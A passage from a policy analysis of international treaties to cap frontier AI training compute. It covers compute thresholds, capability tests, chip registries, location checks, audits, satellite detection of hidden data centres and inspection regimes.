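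The threefold figure is uncertain, and MIRI says more recent data suggest a much faster trend. If the true rate were tenfold a year, the limit would weaken by a factor of a thousand in three years. An average also hides sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of average progress. A treaty body could plan for steady progress but might get no warning of another such jump.

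Developers can also improve a model without a larger initial training run. They can use post-training to make it better at reasoning or using software, and they can let it work longer on each problem at run time. MIRI's strict limits apply to compute used in training and post-training, but not at run time. Scher and colleagues concede that if someone has already trained a model that could do catastrophic harm, rules must also cover running it, which would require more invasive controls.

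A broader definition of training compute would close some of these gaps. The definition in *Keep the Future Human* includes data preparation, fine-tuning and any other computation behind the model. It also includes the compute of any AI that produced the training data, unless a human has significantly changed that data. This rule would stop a developer from training a small model on a large model's answers and declaring only the small run. But it would be hard to apply to text from the internet, because nobody knows how much of it came from AI.

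The limit has to keep falling, because a fixed limit becomes looser as algorithms improve. MIRI's draft seems weakest here, since the United States and China can each veto a permanent change. Scher and colleagues see the need for consensus as protection against pressure to relax the rules, but a state that wants looser rules only has to block every reduction. It would be safer to make the limit fall by a set factor each year unless both states agreed to hold it. However, a lower limit would cover smaller facilities, which are harder to find.

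### Whether compute is a good enough measure

Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, published a well-known critique of compute thresholds in 2024. MIRI cites her work for three weaknesses: compute tracks ability only roughly, the effect of compute used after initial training is poorly understood, and experts haven't agreed on how to count compute. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended such thresholds the same year, but MIRI also cites their work for the point that compute is only loosely connected to risk. Both sides can therefore agree that a threshold may cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

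This critique is much stronger against a ban than against a duty to report. If crossing the limit only means that a regulator takes a closer look, mistakes do little harm, and a rough measure that developers know in advance is good enough. If crossing it is forbidden, a mistake will either block a useful model or risk allowing what the treaty was meant to prevent.

MIRI answers that no better measure is available for a ban. Developers use "scaling laws" to predict from small experiments how accurately a larger model will predict text. But those laws assume fixed algorithms and data, and nobody knows how to tell from the predicted accuracy which dangerous abilities a model will have. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake hard.

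That is a good argument for a low limit, but not for 10²⁴ in particular. The same uncertainty would justify 10²³, and somebody who thinks the danger begins at a much higher level, or doesn't exist, could settle on 10²⁷. MIRI admits that its number is a gamble and says that negotiators should examine it much more closely. A government that signs should understand that it is choosing how much risk to accept, because nobody can yet calculate a safe number.

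### Limits based on what a model can do

A treaty could instead forbid particular abilities. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests as examples copying itself without human help, doing a large share of today's mental work, and carrying out cyberattacks at a set level of skill. Such a limit would not weaken as algorithms improved, because a model's legality would depend on its abilities, not its size.

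The difficulty is measuring what a model can do. Tests can be run only during or after training, which may be too late, and they find only the dangers that testers thought to look for. A model's score also depends on how hard the testers try to bring out its abilities, so a developer who wants to pass has a reason not to try very hard. Scher and colleagues add that a new way of prompting could make an old model perform much better on a critical test, so a model could pass one month and fail the next without further training.

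A company should therefore not be the only judge of its own model. Under MIRI's draft, the treaty's technical body would run the tests itself, at its own facilities or at monitored data centres. It could give governments a summary, but they would not get access to one another's models unless the owner agreed. This would protect trade secrets, but China and the United States would each have to trust the technical body's findings about the other's models.

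Al Ramiah and colleagues would use tests for a more practical purpose, to adjust the compute limit. An expert panel would give models a broad set of tasks and note when a model reached a known score with less compute than before. If a score that used to take 10²⁵ FLOP now took half as much, the panel could halve the limit. The panel would only have to notice that training had become more efficient, not recognise every dangerous ability. The panel would need a supply of new models to test, which is a good reason to monitor runs well below the strict limit, as MIRI proposes.

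Regulators would also need authority to act quickly on the panel's findings. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite the European Union's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update the compute thresholds without full approval from the European Parliament.

### When to raise the limit

Most supporters of a limit expect states to raise it one day, but few say when. Finke looked at arms-control and environmental treaties from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement and found none with criteria for ending the treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Instead, they mainly set out how a state can leave.

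Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the limit, including a years-long record of solving alignment problems, agreement among experts that the methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. Finke grades such conditions by how accurately they track the danger, how easily states can verify them, how much sovereignty they preserve, and whether earlier treaties offer a precedent. Progress in safety research and society's readiness for advanced AI is the only condition he rates high for accuracy, but he rates it medium for verifiability. A fixed end date is easy to verify but nearly useless as a sign of safety. A long period without AI incidents is a flawed condition because someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an incident, and because safe use of today's models proves little about stronger ones.

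One of Finke's examples shows how a safety condition could mislead. Testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. In an open challenge, several people did so within five days. If states had made passing the closed test the condition for raising the limit, they would have raised it too early.

Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice. States would sign a five-year agreement and set up an organisation to propose conditions. These would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If states could not agree on the conditions in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

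Finke's five-year agreement reflects how little anyone knows, but it gives too much power to a state that wants to race. That state could reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and let the agreement expire. MIRI's draft has no end date, so its restrictions stay in force if states fail to agree. That is the better default if states fear superintelligence, though it will make some of them less willing to sign. States would also need to lower the compute limit regularly during Finke's five years, because threefold progress each year would otherwise weaken it by a factor of 243.

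Finke would also let a state withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice rather than the twelve in MIRI's draft. He chose four because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, and members need time to respond if an outsider starts building one. But a member that leaves may already have the chips, and with 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation it could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days. Twelve months' notice would give the other members more time to react. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

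## Checking declared chips and data centres

A state that joined a regime would begin by declaring how many AI chips it has, what type they are and which buildings they are in. Inspectors would then have to verify that the declaration is accurate and that the chips do only what the state claims. Satellite images and power records may help to find chips that a state has left out, but inspectors can enter the buildings that house declared chips.

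The factory registers each chip. The regime then tracks it to a known site, confirms that it stays there, checks what it runs, and later audits the records.

### From the factory to a known site

A chip registry would list each AI chip as it leaves the factory and record every change of owner or location until the chip is destroyed. The IAEA keeps similar accounts of nuclear material. Because smugglers can scrape off serial numbers, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) discusses identifying chips by tiny manufacturing differences in the silicon that are unique to each chip. Unlike an ordinary registry, which needs only engineering work, this method still needs research.

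Fewer than two dozen plants made advanced chips in 2023, which makes registration practical. Koopmanschap and Barten identify packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory, as even more concentrated. No other company does it at a scale comparable to TSMC's, so inspectors at a handful of packaging plants could register most new frontier AI chips. If a plant refused to let inspectors track its output, the parties would halt its production. Koopmanschap and Barten expect such a regime to be technically sufficient today, but it would depend on the Chinese government to halt production at Chinese plants.

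A registry is less reliable once chips leave the factory. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a common smuggling route in which a shell company in Malaysia or another third country imports chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. The registry would still list those chips in the third country.

### Confirming that the chips stay there

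The cheapest check on location uses the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. Light covers 300 km in a millisecond and the signal must travel both ways, so a chip that replies in *t* milliseconds is at most 150 × *t* km away. If a chip declared to be in Kuala Lumpur answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it must be within 750 km of that server. A chip smuggled to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, would need at least 17 milliseconds to reply.

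Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years, and Transformer reports a successful demonstration on H100s. But only a fast reply is informative, because a slow one may just mean a busy network, and a chip that is off doesn't reply at all. Scher and Thiergart warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location, for instance by having another device answer from the approved site.

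Location checks are already spreading because the United States wants to enforce its export controls. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that specialise in renting out AI hardware, will have to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). A program on each server sends data to a cloud service that Nvidia runs (TecnoAndroid, *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri*, 2026). On the two newest generations of chips, it can also confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine. The software covers more than 100,000 chips, roughly 0.5% of the world's frontier AI chips. Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for customers who fail to comply (TechRadar, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*).

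The US Congress may soon make some form of chip tracking compulsory through the Chip Security Act. The bill Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification. The version a House committee passed in March 2026, as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), allows a year and accepts periodic audits at the customer's site as an alternative to location checks. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that operators can move evidence before an audit unless auditors arrive at random or at very short notice. The objection is sound and would apply equally to a treaty.

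A US bill would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. On 3 December 2026 congressional leaders gave the last approval needed to include it in the annual defence act, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the act, as it has done every year for half a century. An industry group that includes Nvidia had earlier called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that in November the Trump administration had discussed the bill with lawmakers but had not endorsed it.

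A treaty would need more than Fleet Intelligence, which sends its data to an American company for the benefit of American officials. China would have little reason to trust that data about American data centres. A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it, since a company in one country can rent hardware in another. American rules on such remote access took effect only on 19 November 2026.

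Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could immediately begin visiting declared data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras, mainly to make sure that no chips leave. Physical inspection is the only verification method that Ansari rates as ready now, but it takes a lot of labour. Visiting inspectors also see only what happens during the visit, so a strict regime would keep inspectors and tamper-proof cameras at the site permanently.

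Inspectors can also confirm that a chip is off, which is far easier than working out what a running chip is doing. Koopmanschap and Barten's fallback is for operators to power down, under observation, any hardware that the checks leave in doubt, and in the worst case to shut the whole facility. A halt is therefore easier to verify than licensed development, though everyone loses the useful work the chips would have done.

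### Checking what the chips run

Power meters are the simplest way to monitor activity inside a data centre. Large training runs draw high, steady power. BLOOM, an open language model released in 2022, drew an average of about 150 kilowatts during training. Ansari reports that software recognised AI training from power, network traffic and chip activity with 95% accuracy across ten types of model.

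But nobody in that test was trying to hide anything, and researchers have not systematically tested such software against operators who disguise their work. Even a 5% false-alarm rate would produce 50 false alarms a day at a data centre that ran 1,000 harmless jobs daily.

Inspectors could restrict the connections between chips to make training impractical, instead of trying to recognise it. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of, say, 128 chips with fast connections inside the group and a very slow one to the outside. The slow connection would hinder training across groups, because chips that train a model together have to keep exchanging gradients, the numbers that determine how to adjust the weights. A group could still run a chatbot, because users exchange only text with it, which takes little bandwidth.

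For a model with 100 billion weights, one full exchange of gradients is 200 gigabytes at two bytes per number. A link of one megabyte per second can carry well over 100,000 words of text a second, but it would need 2.3 days for that exchange. Conventional training needs many thousands of exchanges.

Newer training methods need much less communication, and Ansari notes that startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections. A group of chips can also train a model alone, given enough time. At 40% utilisation, 128 H100s would reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven and a half months, but would need 62 years to reach 10²⁶. Restricting connections therefore helps enforce a high compute threshold much more than a low one.

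On-chip mechanisms, functions built into the chip, could give the most precise information. H100s already count their own operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and an owner could falsify them with little difficulty. One proposal would spread 10,000 small security circuits across a chip, taking up less than 1% of its area in total. Each circuit would use up an allowance as the chip worked. Another proposal, FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), would put a separate processor next to the AI chip, inside a case that wipes its secrets if somebody opens it.

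Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a fixed compute threshold would become between 400 and 6,600 times looser over those five and a half to eight years.

Rival states would also have to trust the chips. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, point out that nobody can check the whole structure of a cutting-edge chip without destroying it. They see more promise in devices outside the chip, for example in network equipment. These can be simple enough for rivals to inspect, or even to manufacture together in older factories. Such devices look like the better choice for a treaty between the United States and China, because neither would have to trust the other's chipmakers.

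### Auditing the record

For an audit, the operator keeps a log of everything its chips have run. Inspectors pick entries at random, rerun them on a computer that both sides trust, and compare the results. If a fraction *f* of the entries is false and each rerun of a false entry exposes it, the probability of catching at least one in *n* checks is:

**1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ**

If 5% of the log is false, 60 checks have about a 95% chance of catching it. If 1% is false, it takes about 300 checks to have the same chance. The operator then has to show that the verified jobs account for nearly all the time its chips were available, leaving too little for a forbidden run. Specialists call this compute accounting.

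Inspectors who rerun a job must decide how much difference in the results to tolerate, because the same job can give slightly different results each time. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also lists as unsolved the problem of detecting code and data that an operator has designed to fool a partial rerun.

A regime that licenses some training also needs proof that a declared run really produced a given model. Otherwise a developer could declare a small, legal run and present a model from a larger one. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to check:

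1. Firmware on the chip, its built-in control software, occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of the training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights.
3. An inspector retrieves a snapshot and asks for the transcript of the run that produced it.
4. The inspector reruns a few stretches of the training to check that each intermediate version leads to the next.

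Shavit also proposes monitoring the chip supply chain, so that nobody can build up a large stock of chips whose snapshots inspectors never see. Consumer computers would be exempt.

The reruns need not be expensive. If inspectors divided a run of 10²⁶ FLOP into 10,000 equal segments and reran 60 of them, they would need 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 17 days on 1,000 H100s. Those chips cost around $30 million at 2025 prices. A building secure enough for two rival governments to trust might well cost more than the chips.

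Making the proof resistant to fraud is harder. Step 4 is based on "proof of learning", which researchers first described in 2021. Ansari still classes it as research because no existing version is secure and efficient enough.

### What the inspectors would learn

A developer that gives auditors its code, training data and weights exposes nearly everything a competitor would want to steal. Harack and colleagues suggest a way for inspectors to test this material without seeing it.

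One proposed method of checking declared chips relies on cryptographic commitments, which are short strings that a computer calculates from files. Nobody can work out a file from its string, but if the owner later substitutes a different file, it won't match. While a developer's chips were running, the hardware would produce commitments to the code, data and weights. The developer would later send the files to a neutral data centre that the states had built and secured together. Computers there would confirm that the files matched the commitments, run the inspecting state's tests on them, and release only the agreed result, such as whether a run had stayed below the limit. The inspecting state could also keep its tests secret so that developers could not prepare for them.

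Some leading chips already have "confidential computing" features that could produce the commitments. But according to Ansari, these features do not yet work for training across many chips, and researchers have repeatedly broken similar protections on ordinary processors. New network hardware could produce the commitments instead, but Harack and colleagues say it is still unknown how difficult, expensive and slow it would be to install widely.

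The neutral data centre would also be a very attractive target for spies, because it would handle several countries' most valuable models, and one state's secret test could contain code that copies the other's model. Harack and colleagues therefore call for work on ways to show that a secret test does only what its owner claims.

Cryptography can't hide what a resident inspector sees, such as the size and layout of a site. Baker and colleagues would limit the intrusion by applying verification only to large-scale computing. If the verification devices could also shut chips down, several parties would have to approve any shutdown.

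### A training run disguised as ordinary use

Suppose a state declares a data centre with 10,000 H100s and claims that all of them run a finished chatbot, when 2,000 are actually training a new model. At 40% utilisation, those 2,000 chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about two weeks.

The registry, the location checks and the cameras would show nothing wrong, because every chip is where it should be. The power meters might raise suspicion, because training draws steady power while a chatbot is busier by day than by night. But steady power wouldn't prove that the chips were training a model, since the operator could be giving the chatbot other work in the quiet hours. A network tap, which copies the traffic between chips, would give better evidence, because it would show the 2,000 chips exchanging far more data with one another than separate copies of a chatbot need to.

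The operator would also have to put something in the log for those 2,000 chips. It could invent conversations, but the answers would have to match what the chatbot produces in a rerun, and generating them would use the compute the operator wanted to divert. It could enter real conversations twice, but inspectors can search for duplicates.

The operator could lie more convincingly by blaming inefficiency. It could log only the chatbot's real work and claim that all 10,000 chips ran at 32% utilisation, when 8,000 ran at 40% and the other 2,000 did undeclared work. To detect this, inspectors would need to know what utilisation such a workload should reach, which is another open problem on Baker and colleagues' list. If inspectors could account for only 95% of the compute, the operator could hide the work of 500 chips. Those chips would take 58 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and almost 16 years to reach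 10²⁶, so a low limit requires much more accurate accounting.

Snapshots of the weights on a chip would be the most direct way to tell whether it is training a model or only running one. A finished model's weights don't change while people use it, so if the weights keep changing, the operator has to explain why. Snapshots would even help detect reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training in which the model generates large amounts of text and learns from the results. Much of this activity looks like ordinary use from outside. But inspectors can't trust the snapshots unless the firmware that takes them is secure against tampering by the chip's owner, and no such system is ready. For now, inspectors would have to rely on network measurements, direct access to the code, and perhaps an employee willing to talk.

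### How long it would take to prepare

Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms for readiness. Some of them, such as export controls, are ways of enforcing a rule. The ratings most relevant to declared chips are:

| Readiness | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Physical inspection, rough power monitoring, cloud companies' own records, recognition of training where the operator cooperates |
| Needs engineering but no basic research | Chip registries, location checks by software |
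| Needs research and development | On-chip metering, confidential computing for large training runs, proof of training, FlexHEG |
| Speculative | Training that starts only when several governments approve it cryptographically, chips with built-in limits on their connections |

Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least mature. That is true of the hardware, but a treaty may not have to wait for it. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for missing technology, so two governments that were frightened enough could start with inspectors and cameras. They would expose more secrets than if they waited for the hardware.

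The three main verification schemes differ in how they handle this.

| Scheme | Scope | Approach | Preparation | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Thousands of chips running for months | Six layers, each meant to be able to verify compliance by itself | Little for methods that rely on staff, significant research for the rest | Trusted computers for reruns, sensors, perhaps replacement of insecure chips |
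| Harack and colleagues | Small data centres as well as large ones | Commitments from chips or network hardware, checked in a neutral data centre | A few years of serious effort | Verification hardware and the neutral data centre |
| Scher and Thiergart | Possibly quite small data centres | Inspectors first, with technology replacing some of their access later | None for basic inspections, under two years to design and test one version of FlexHEG, years for most other tools | Inspectors' continuing access, trusted computers for reruns |

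Baker and colleagues' six layers are on-chip features, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. If each had a 50% chance of catching a violation and they failed independently, together they would catch it 98% of the time, but they would not be fully independent. A state that staffed a secret project with loyal officers would weaken whistleblowing and interviews, and the taps and sensors both depend on trusted computers to analyse their data.

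Harack and colleagues think devices outside the chip might take only several months to design, build and install, while Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around them until research has made substantial progress. Both may be right, since a device that works is much easier to make than one that withstands a hostile government with physical access to it.

*AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes two small pilot projects from 2026 but gives no results. Amodo is testing network taps and reruns on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips, whereas a frontier data centre holds many thousands of chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, has fitted racks of H100 servers with verification equipment for a government-funded "red team" to attack. The red team controls the test plan and publishes its findings even when a mechanism fails.

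## Finding compute that has not been declared

Inspectors could check every declared data centre and still miss one that a state had left off its list. To find it, a verification regime would have to work out how many chips are missing from the declarations, then search for buildings where they might be running.

Most of the search for undeclared compute would take place at the start of an agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if a regime tracks every new chip from the factory onwards, a state can hide only chips that already existed when the agreement began.

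### Counting the missing chips

Counting AI chips starts with production and sales. Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. These figures appear to be in H100-equivalents rather than physical chips, because Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at about 5 million H100-equivalents, or a quarter of the world total.

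About 1.1 million of the remaining 4.5 million belong to Chinese customers, whom Epoch AI treats as a single group. The other 3.4 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. They treat that figure as an approximate upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

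The ceiling is less certain than it looks, because nobody traced the 15.7 million chips to their owners. Epoch AI estimated total sales, largely from chipmakers' revenue, and divided them among buyers using company statements, analysts' estimates and capital spending. The estimates show roughly how many chips each buyer bought but not where the chips are, so a government could still leave some of a known company's chips out of its declaration.

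Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. The estimate combines two calculations. One starts with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and press reports allege were diverted or went missing, then adjusts for false allegations and unnoticed smuggling. The other multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by estimated sales per seller. The 90% interval is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is discovered. Epoch AI's figure for Chinese owners excludes smuggled chips, so most of them are probably still assigned to buyers elsewhere in its data.

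Governments could do better than outside researchers because they can demand private records. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a proposed deal between the United States and China. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, says the deal would let the two countries track down 98.5% of existing chips. Most of these are in data centres too big to hide easily, and the countries could trace the rest through customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The missing 1.5% would still be about 300,000 H100-equivalents out of 20.2 million. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the group says it has "substantial uncertainty" about its model of covert projects.

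Investigators can also look for the other equipment a data centre needs. Baker and colleagues suggest using information from suppliers of specialised components, which could expose a site even if its chips were smuggled. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) proposes using customs records, which could show where such equipment crossed a border.

### What satellites can see

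Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. These data centres are recognisable by their cooling equipment. A facility of this size takes up only about 2,000 square metres but must shed as much heat as a much larger building. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings over 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so an array of towers beside a small building is unusual.

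Facilities below that size are much harder to detect. A facility with 1,000 H100-equivalents uses the same sort of cooling equipment as a hospital or a hotel. One with 100 is indistinguishable from an ordinary business from outside the building.

The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single open-source study, a 2025 project by Joshua Clymer. His image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. The largest of those four drew 3.2 megawatts, so the study provides little evidence about data centres between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that one study can show that detection is possible at a certain size, but not that it is impossible at smaller sizes. Intelligence agencies may have methods that open-source researchers don't know about.

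These findings also assume that nobody is trying to hide the facility. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a state could hide sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal. They describe this part of their analysis as under-investigated and very uncertain.

Finding a data centre somewhere in a country is also harder than recognising one in a photograph. Epoch AI's public catalogue shows how far open researchers have got. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 15% of global AI compute comes from the first edition, which covered 13 large American sites, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By September 2026 the catalogue covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of global AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

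That is fast progress, but much of it depends on owners publicising their sites. Epoch AI finds sites through company announcements, news reports and social media as well as satellite images. Only three of the 86 sites are in China, which Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes to the limits of open sources rather than to where companies are building. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI thinks many data centres below 100 megawatts may go unreported even in the United States, and that they could add up to a lot of compute.

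### Whose consent each method needs

A state can photograph another country from orbit without its permission. Earlier arms-control treaties protected this practice. The 1972 treaty on anti-ballistic missiles, for example, barred each side from interfering with the other's national technical means, such as satellites and signals interception. Scher and colleagues use the same language in their draft. The IAEA routinely uses satellite images to assess what states report and to plan inspections.

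Other methods need more cooperation.

| Method | Whose consent it needs | What it can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Production and sales records | Chipmakers and the states where they operate | Who bought chips, and roughly how many |
| Satellite images | Nobody's | Large sites and new construction |
| Images from aircraft and drones | The target state, for access to its airspace | A closer view of the outside of a building |
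| Electricity data | The utility company, and in practice its government | Large, steady loads |
| Foreign intelligence | Nobody's | Leads on sites of any size, but unpredictably |
| Whistleblowers | Nobody's, though the target state can punish them | Evidence from inside a secret project |
| Challenge inspections | The target state, in advance through a treaty or case by case | Confirmation that a suspected site has or lacks AI chips |

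Sales records are especially useful because the state under suspicion often doesn't control them. If a Gulf state buys Nvidia chips, the records are in the United States and Taiwan. Electricity data would normally come from the suspected state itself, which could withhold or falsify the data. A rival could also try to steal the data. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that US intelligence agencies develop their own means of monitoring AI compute so that they do not depend on another government's cooperation.

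Insiders may be the best source of information on small sites. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblower programmes as very useful for international checks on clusters of 16 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Their draft offers whistleblowers and their families asylum and help with travel. The rating seems too optimistic for the smallest clusters, because a small site employs few people. If each insider independently had a 1% chance per year of reporting a secret project, the chance that at least one of 100 insiders would report it in a given year would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With ten insiders, it would be under 10%. Nobody knows the real figure for each insider, and a state could lower it by picking loyal staff.

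A challenge inspection could then settle the matter. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a state must let inspectors in within 24 hours of the Executive Council's approval. In the meantime, other parties can watch the site and search vehicles that leave. Both the inspected state and the state that requested the inspection must accept the team's members. The draft allows at most 20 such inspections a year on a state's territory, unless the Council changes the limit. Because the United States and China have vetoes, they would have to consent twice, when they sign and again when suspicion arises.

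Inspectors need to look inside declared data centres as well. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) recommends checking areas that supposedly contain no chips, then using cameras to make sure they stay empty.

### False alarms

A large, steady electrical load is far more likely to be something other than a secret AI data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, probably an undercount, and many of them do no AI work. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone, which draw up to 500 megawatts each. Aluminium smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospitals also draw power day and night.

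Suppose a country has 1,000 such sites and one of them conceals an AI data centre. A detection method has a 90% chance of flagging that site and a 5% chance of flagging each of the others. These rates are invented, because no one has published reliable ones for a whole country. The method will produce about 50 false alarms, so each flagged site has less than a 2% chance of being the right one. If inspectors chose sites for their 20 visits at random from those flagged, they would have only about a 35% chance of finding the data centre in the first year.

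If a second method had the same error rates but its mistakes were independent of the first's, the number of sites wrongly flagged by both would fall to two or three, few enough to inspect, though both would flag the real site only 81% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest combining satellite images with electricity data for this reason, since a building that looks normal may still use an unusual amount of power.

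This approach fails for small sites. The United States has millions of businesses whose electricity use could resemble that of 100 H100-equivalents. If a method wrongly flagged 5% of just one million of these businesses, inspectors would have 50,000 sites to visit.

False alarms also cause political problems. Every unnecessary inspection lets foreigners see inside a factory or laboratory, and a state that has asked for several fruitless visits will find it harder to get support for the next. Inspectors can dismiss most mistakes quickly, because anyone inside a smelter can see that it isn't a data centre. A cryptocurrency mine or an ordinary data centre would take longer to rule out, because inspectors would have to check what kind of chips it contained.

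### Which limits present detection can support

Whether 10,000 hidden chips matter depends on the treaty's limit. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s perform 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. The table uses the same assumptions to show how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach the proposed strict training limits.

| Undetected cluster | 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI) | 10²⁵ FLOP (Al Ramiah and colleagues) | 10²⁷ FLOP (*A Narrow Path*, Aguirre) |
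|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 10,000 H100s | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 100 H100s | 9.5 months | 8 years | 790 years |

A regime needs time to find a site, argue about it and act. If it wants a violation to take at least a year, it has to find every cluster larger than *N*, where *L* is the limit in FLOP and a year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds:

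***N* = *L* / (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷)**

For a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, *N* is about 79,000 H100s. For 10²⁵ it is about 790, and for 10²⁴ it is 79.

Satellites can therefore support a limit of 10²⁷ today if all the chips are in one place. A site with 79,000 H100s would be well above the minimum size that is normally visible, although Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberate concealment at that size. Remote detection cannot support a limit of 10²⁵ or 10²⁴, so a treaty with either limit would have to rely on sales records, whistleblowers and inspections to find small clusters.

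The margin at 10²⁷ wouldn't last long. If the limit were cut to a third each year to keep up with better algorithms, it would be about 1.1 × 10²⁶ after two years. *N* would then be about 8,800 H100s, slightly below the size that satellites reliably detect.

*A Narrow Path* proposes a strict limit on hardware speed equivalent to about 10,000 H100s, which is almost exactly the size at which satellites begin to detect clusters reliably. But the plan would also require a licence for clusters of about 100 H100s or more, and a satellite has little chance of finding an unlicensed cluster at the low end of that range.

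Scher and colleagues would rely on registration rather than satellites to find undeclared compute. They would register all clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. Each deadline falls just before a cluster of that size could reach 10²⁴ FLOP on their faster assumptions, under which 10,000 H100s need 1.2 days. The schedule is well designed for a government that wants to find every cluster in its own country, but it offers much less protection against a government that is hiding one.

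A low limit that nobody can fully enforce may still be useful. A state with 1,000 hidden H100s could break MIRI's limit within a month, but it would need about eight years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the size of the largest runs in 2025. The low limit gives inspectors time to act between the first illegal run and the most dangerous one, though better algorithms would shorten that time.

### Training across many sites

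All these calculations assume that the hidden chips are in one building. If ten sites with 1,000 H100s each could train a model together as efficiently as one site with 10,000, they would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in the same 29 days, and each site would be too small for satellites to detect reliably. The regime would then have to limit the total number of missing chips rather than the size of the largest building.

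Keeping a run of 10²⁷ FLOP at least a year away is a much harder standard to meet. Inspectors would have to account for 99.6% of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents, leaving no more than 79,000 missing. Accounting for 98.5%, the AI Futures Project's figure, would not be enough if one state controlled all the missing compute, because 300,000 H100-equivalents could complete the run in a little over three months.

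This is close to the worst case, because the missing chips probably belong to many different owners, and a project spread over dozens of sites would need more staff, any of whom might talk. But long-distance training is advancing. In 2026, developers trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, across distant sites connected by the internet. A treaty meant to last for decades should therefore account for larger projects of this kind.

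### Chips made in China

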